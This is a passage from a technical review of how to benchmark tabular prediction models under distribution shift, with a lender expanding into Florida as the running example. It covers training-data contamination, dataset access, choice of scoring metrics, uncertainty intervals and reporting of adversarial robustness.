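Memorisation can also look like distribution shift. Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the next day's value of the NASDAQ share index from the previous 20 days. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which was covered by its training data, and 1.30% for 2022, which was not. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% in 2022. A benchmark that compared the two years would show a large drop in accuracy, mostly because the model could no longer rely on memorised values.

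*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examined Tabula-8B, a language model further trained on about four million tables from the web. The model was 99.6% accurate on a table about women's employment, but all 753 of the table's rows were in its training data, with their labels and under slightly different column names. Of the ten datasets on which the model did best, eight had a problem of this kind.

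Searching for identical rows would have missed one of the eight. The task was to predict the weekday of an exercise session from its date. The sessions did not appear in the training data, but one test date appeared next to its weekday 844 times in unrelated tables, so the model could have memorised the answer.

Gorla and Puduppully also trained a comparison model from the same base model, using general instructions and 10,000 examples of one answer format. On 12 financial tasks in that format, Tabula-8B beat the rate of always guessing the most common answer by 66.1 points, compared with 48.2 for the comparison model. On 14 other tasks, the two margins were almost equal, at 6.5 and 6.7 points. This is consistent with memorisation, since the financial tables are the widely copied ones, though Tabula-8B may also have learned something general about prices. The search covered only the model's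 best results, so it can't be used to estimate how common contamination is across the benchmark.

Most TabPFN models carry less of this risk because their developers pretrain them on artificial tables. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued the training on 71 real tables. To avoid overlap with the 29 test tables, which all had at most 10,000 rows, the developers trained only on larger tables and compared column names. Those filters would catch a plain copy, but a test table could still be an extract from a larger training table with its columns renamed.

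Detecting contamination remains unreliable. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) tests language models with multiple-choice questions about a dataset, but calls its own method incomplete. It warns that contamination can exaggerate both models' scores and the differences between them. The safest test rows did not exist when pretraining ended, or never left the lender. If no such rows are available, a benchmark builder can ask developers what their models trained on, search that material for facts as well as rows, and check whether harmless changes to the table lower the score.

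### Public data or realistic data?

Restricting access can protect a test table from being memorised. Bordt and colleagues found no memorised rows in five of the tables they tested. One of these came from the credit-scoring company FICO, which requires registration before a download. The models could give its column names but could not reproduce its rows. This protection is fragile, though. BeyondArena took what appears to be the same home-equity loan data from a copy someone had uploaded to Kaggle.

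Restrictions on access and sharing also make results harder to reproduce. Researchers who want the MIMIC intensive care records have to complete training and sign an agreement that forbids sharing them, so a benchmark can publish the code that prepares the data but not the prepared table. Kaggle requires each user to accept a competition's licence, and it has withdrawn at least one competition dataset. BeyondArena publishes the preparation code for every dataset and a combined backup copy in case a source disappears. Its developers say the backup is not meant as a way to redistribute the originals, but other benchmark builders should check whether their licences allow such a copy.

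A benchmark should consider ethical objections to a dataset as well as its licence. BeyondArena dropped a widely used diabetes table about the Pima people, citing ethical concerns that a historian raised in 2017. It excludes data when the people it describes, or those who created it, have asked researchers not to use it for machine learning.

A lender's private records are the most realistic test of its own model and probably the least contaminated, but outsiders can't check the result. They can check results on public loan data, but those loans are older and may be in the models' training data. Running the same code on both is a reasonable compromise. BeyondArena includes a temporal task with about 1.06 million Lending Club loans, which could serve as the public dataset. If the models rank differently on the two datasets, the lender should trust its own data and other researchers should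 be cautious about both.

### A specification for the loan model

For a lender that wants to know which model to use in Florida, the choices could be:

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Default within 12 months of issue |
| Training rows | Loans issued from 2018 to 2022 in Ohio, Texas and Nevada |
| Test rows | Loans issued in 2024, from Florida (OOD) and from the three old states (ID), without customers who appear in training |
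| Validation | Predict each old state from the other two, choose the settings with the best average, then let the final model use all training loans |
| Florida loans for tuning | None in the main comparison; a separate one may give every model the same 500, which don't count towards the score |
| Columns | Only those known when the application arrives |
| Preparation | Codes, averages and scales from training loans only, with one code for unseen categories; each model may keep or drop the state column, depending on validation |
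| Budget | The same spending on computing for each family, including predictions, with default scores reported too |
| Pretrained models | Only those whose developers can rule out that pretraining included the test loans |
| Publication | All code, the number of loans in each split and the reasons for exclusions, plus results from the closest equivalent test on Lending Club loans |

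## Which scores allow a fair comparison under shift?

A lender that has fixed its data, splits and tuning rules still has to choose a score for comparing models. The choice affects how much a shift appears to reduce performance and can change which model looks most robust.

### When accuracy falls but the model is no worse

Suppose a model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and refuses 70% of those who would default. Counting repayment as the positive outcome, the model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a share π of applicants would repay,

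accuracy = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of loan applicants who would repay and 70% of those who would not. If these rates stay fixed while the share of applicants who would repay falls from 80% to 20%, accuracy drops by 12 points, from 0.86 to 0.74. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, stays at 0.80.

ROC AUC also stays the same if the distribution of scores within each class doesn't change, which is the case under strict label shift. It compares the scores of random repayers with those of random defaulters, so the sizes of the two classes don't matter.

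Accuracy and ROC AUC can show very different gaps under shift, as they do on HELOC, the TableShift task where the share of positive labels more than doubles. Gardner and colleagues found an accuracy gap of −22.6 points on HELOC, by far the largest of the three tasks on which Loza and colleagues later tested foundation models. In Loza and colleagues' ROC AUC results, Childhood Lead has the largest gap, and none of the three gaps exceeds 0.060. The comparison is loose, because the two teams tested different models and a point of accuracy isn't equivalent to 0.01 of ROC AUC. Still, HELOC's large accuracy gap is poor evidence that models rank its new borrowers much worse.

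ROC AUC can fall under some shifts that do not make a model's predictions worse. In the advertising example from the first section, where a campaign attracts more applicants with low incomes, a model that predicts everyone's risk exactly has a ROC AUC of 0.65 before the campaign and 0.60 after it. The model cannot be improved in either population, but income separates defaulters from repayers less well after the campaign.

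### What a ranking score leaves out

If all of a model's predicted default probabilities halve when it is used in Florida, the ranking of applicants stays the same, and so does the ROC AUC. But an applicant who should have received 0.6 now gets 0.3, so a lender that rejects applicants above 0.5 approves the loan.

*Beyond IID* uses ROC AUC for yes-or-no tasks because tuning the threshold can't affect it. That makes sense when the test rows resemble the training rows, since a user can set the threshold on validation data. But a lender entering Florida has no Florida outcomes to set it with, and a threshold chosen on its old loans may work poorly there. A comparison under shift should therefore also include balanced accuracy, or the cost of wrong decisions, at that threshold.

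Log-loss tests the probabilities themselves. For an outcome y of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability p, it is

−[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)].

Log-loss is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true risk. For an applicant whose true risk is 20%, the expected log-loss is 0.50 if the model predicts 20% and 0.59 if it predicts 40%. *Beyond IID* uses log-loss for tasks with more than two classes. Correcting the models' probabilities after training would have improved 9 of its 11 models on those tasks and changed the ranking somewhat (a rank correlation of 0.85). A correction fitted to old outcomes may not suit a new population, so log-loss on the OOD rows is worth reporting even for a model that is well calibrated on the original population.

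Developers should also tune each model for the score they report. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) found this crucial on two image datasets from WILDS. If a model is tuned for accuracy but ranked by log-loss, it may lose only because of that mismatch.

### A small gap can belong to a bad model

On HELOC, LightGBM has a smaller shift gap than XGBoost (−22.6 points against −31.4), although it is less accurate in both populations. The same happens in predicting who receives food stamps, a task where the models learned more than a constant answer. CatBoost's accuracy falls from 84.9% to 82.5%, while the accuracy of IRM, a robust training method, falls from 81.2% to 79.5%. IRM has the smaller gap, but CatBoost is three points more accurate in the new region.

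Averages can make this worse when they cover different tasks. In the summary by Gardner and colleagues, the mean gap is −6.8 points for CatBoost and −5.1 for IRM, so IRM looks more robust. But CatBoost's average includes the tutoring website task, where its gap is very large, and IRM never ran on that task. On the nine tasks that both completed, the mean gap is −3.5 for CatBoost and −5.1 for IRM.

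Comparisons of models for the new population should use the OOD score, and only on tasks that every model completed. The gap between in-distribution and OOD scores is useful for describing how one model's performance changed under shift.

### Was the new population harder, or did the model fail to transfer?

Relative regret compares the model with what was achievable in the new population. Liu and colleagues define it for a source population P and a target Q as

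relative regret = E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_P(X))] / min over f of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] − 1,

where f_P is the model trained on the source, and the minimum is the loss of the best model of the same type trained on the target. The lender's model was 84% accurate at home and 78% accurate in Florida. If a model trained in Florida reaches 80% there, four points of the six-point gap come from Florida being harder and two from a failure to transfer. The relative regret is 0.22/0.20 − 1, or 10%. If the Florida model also reaches only 78%, the regret is zero.

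The figures that Liu and colleagues give for Puerto Rico allow a rough lower bound on regret. The Californian income model was wrong about 28.6% of people there, but predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong about only 11%, so the regret is at least 160%. Adding a column on English proficiency raised the model's accuracy to 79.7%, which is still below the 89% from predicting a low income for everyone. The shift gap does not show the size of the regret or that the model does worse than this constant prediction.

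Relative regret is hard to use mainly because it requires enough labelled target rows to train a good model as well as to test it. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues wanted to train on as many target rows as the source model had source rows, but none of their ten datasets had enough. Where possible, they mixed target rows into the training data instead, as with the wheat images. A model trained on both populations may do slightly worse on the target than one trained on the target alone, so this method can understate the failure to transfer. For the wildlife cameras and code repositories, they accepted the ordinary ID score as the reference because they had randomly assigned many similar domains to training and testing.

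Regret can also be misleading when the best loss is tiny. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% error is a regret of 100%, while going from 20% to 30% is a regret of 50%. If each family of models has its own denominator, a family that does badly even when trained on the target can have almost no regret. It is fairer to use the best loss found in any family as the denominator for every model. Regret then ranks models on a single dataset in the same order as OOD loss, so it is mainly useful for interpreting a loss and for comparing datasets.

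### The worst group

An average score can hide a group on which the model performs very badly. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* gives an example in its simulation with two small groups. On test data with four equal groups, the unmodified TabPFN-3 averaged about 66% accuracy but reached only 31% in its worst group, so the other three averaged about 78%.

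Sampling noise biases worst-group scores downward. Suppose a model is truly 80% accurate in each of ten states, and a lender tests it on 100 loans per state. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the ten will be about 74% on average. A lender that saw only this figure might look for a problem that doesn't exist. Testing more rows per group helps, and so does naming the groups before the test. With thousands of small groups, a percentile is more sensible than a minimum. Koh and colleagues, for example, compute a model's accuracy on each reviewer's product reviews and report the 10th percentile across reviewers.

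A low score for one group doesn't show that shift caused it. The group may be harder to predict, as some groups were in the police data that WILDS left out. Relative regret within the group can help to check whether this is the reason.

### Averaging over many datasets

Benchmarks with many datasets need some way to combine them. Elo counts how often one model beats another and ignores the margin. Improvability, the other main score in *Beyond IID*, measures distance: it is the share of a model's error that switching to the best method on that dataset would remove. The two can disagree, as these invented error rates show:

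| | Florida | Georgia | Utah | Maine | Wins | Mean improvability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 3 | 12.5% |
| Model B | 21% | 21% | 21% | 15% | 1 | 3.6% |

Model A wins three comparisons in four, which gives it an Elo lead of about 190 points. Model B is much closer to the best available model on average, because it loses narrowly and wins by a lot. A lender that will operate in only one state, but doesn't yet know which, might prefer B as the safer choice.

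This disagreement occurs in practice on BeyondArena, where tuned and ensembled RealMLP leads by Elo but foundation models rank highest on average by improvability. *Beyond IID* recommends Elo by default but does not make any score mandatory. Publishing the result for each dataset lets readers see why the averages differ.

### How certain is the difference?

HELOC has 278 ID test rows. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent rows is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is about 2.7 points for HELOC at 70% accuracy. The 95% interval is therefore roughly ±5.4 points, too wide to detect most differences between good models. The standard error on the 6,914 OOD rows is only 0.6 points, so nearly all the uncertainty in the gap between ID and OOD accuracy comes from the ID side. For the published gap of −22.6 points, the 95% interval runs from about −28 to −17. Reducing the ID standard error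 to 1 point would take 2,100 ID test rows.

Testing two models on the same rows allows a more precise comparison, because only the rows that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose model A alone is right on 20 of the 278 rows and model B alone is right on 10. A leads by 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of almost 4.

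These formulas assume independent rows, which is often wrong under shift. The tutoring task has 1,906 OOD answers, but they come from ten schools. Gardner and colleagues give its gap a standard error of 1.1 points. If answers from the same school share even a modest amount of their variation, with a correlation ρ of 0.05, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of answers per school, here about 191. That makes it 3.6 points. What matters for predicting the loss at an eleventh school is mostly the number of schools.

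Repeating a run with new random seeds on the same test rows measures only the variation caused by randomness in training. When Gardner and colleagues reran five models on three tasks, nearly all the results stayed within each other's intervals. Researchers also need to state what the number after the ± sign represents. Koh and colleagues report the standard deviation between runs, which is larger than the standard error of the mean.

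The small number of tasks also limits comparison. *TabMF* (2026) represents each dataset as a list of numbers and tests whether the distance between ID and OOD data tracks the published loss of accuracy. Over nine TableShift tasks, its two versions reach rank correlations of 0.933 and 0.917, against 0.850 for the strongest competitor. The paper rightly avoids ranking the methods on nine observations, since a rough 95% interval for 0.933 runs from 0.70 to 0.99, which includes the other two correlations.

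### Scores under attack

Robust accuracy means little without ordinary accuracy beside it, because a model that was already wrong can't be fooled. It also needs the score of a constant answer, since a model that refuses everyone scores 100% in TabularBench. Averaging the recall under attack with the share of good borrowers the model approves removes this loophole, since any constant answer then scores 50%. The last three columns below are calculated from the accuracies and recalls that Simonetto and colleagues publish for the credit data:

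| Network | Bad loans refused under attack | Good loans approved | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, adversarial training with GOGGLE rows | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| STG, adversarial training with CTGAN rows | 81% | 42% | 63% | 62% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial training | 70% | 55% | 65% | 63% |
| RLN, adversarial training | 63% | 61% | 65% | 62% |
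| STG, ordinary training | 54% | 64% | 65% | 59% |

The useless TabNet drops from first place to last. The other three adversarially trained networks are almost equal and differ mainly in how many good borrowers they reject.

Testing at a single budget can also mislead. On phishing URLs, adversarially trained TabNet has the highest recall of the five architectures, 91.8%, at the usual budget of 0.5, but its recall falls to zero at ten times that budget. It also flags about 59% of legitimate addresses. Simonetto and colleagues tested budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 5, and separately varied the number of attack steps. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget shows the budget at which a defence fails. The curve should never rise, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a rise means that the attack missed adversarial examples at the larger budget. If extra steps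 at a fixed budget keep lowering the score, the attack has not converged.

### A minimum report

In the table, "agreed" means that the main benchmarks for that kind of test already follow the practice. The proposals combine practices that individual teams use.

| What to report | Status |
|---|---|
| ID and OOD scores, both on rows not used in training | Agreed |
| The same tasks in every model's average, with results for each task | Publishing each task is common; the shared set is a proposal |
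| Share of each outcome in both test sets, and the scores of a constant answer | Proposal; Gardner and colleagues publish the shares |
| ROC AUC for yes-or-no tasks | Common, but TableShift uses accuracy |
| Balanced accuracy at a threshold fixed on old data, and log-loss | Proposal |
| Relative regret, where there are enough target labels | Proposal; Liu and colleagues use it to describe shifts |
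| Worst-group score, with groups named in advance and their sizes | Common where group proportions change; a proposal elsewhere |
| An interval that reflects the number of test rows and domains, with the spread over seeds shown separately | Intervals are common; counting domains is a proposal |
| Ordinary and robust accuracy under one stated threat model | Agreed |
| Errors on the class that nobody attacks, and a curve over at least three budgets | Proposal; Simonetto and colleagues publish most of the ingredients |

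With this many scores, almost any model can rank first on at least one. Whoever runs the comparison should choose a main score that fits the decision and name it before seeing the results. For the lender, the main score could be the money lost through wrong approvals and refusals in Florida at the threshold it would use there.
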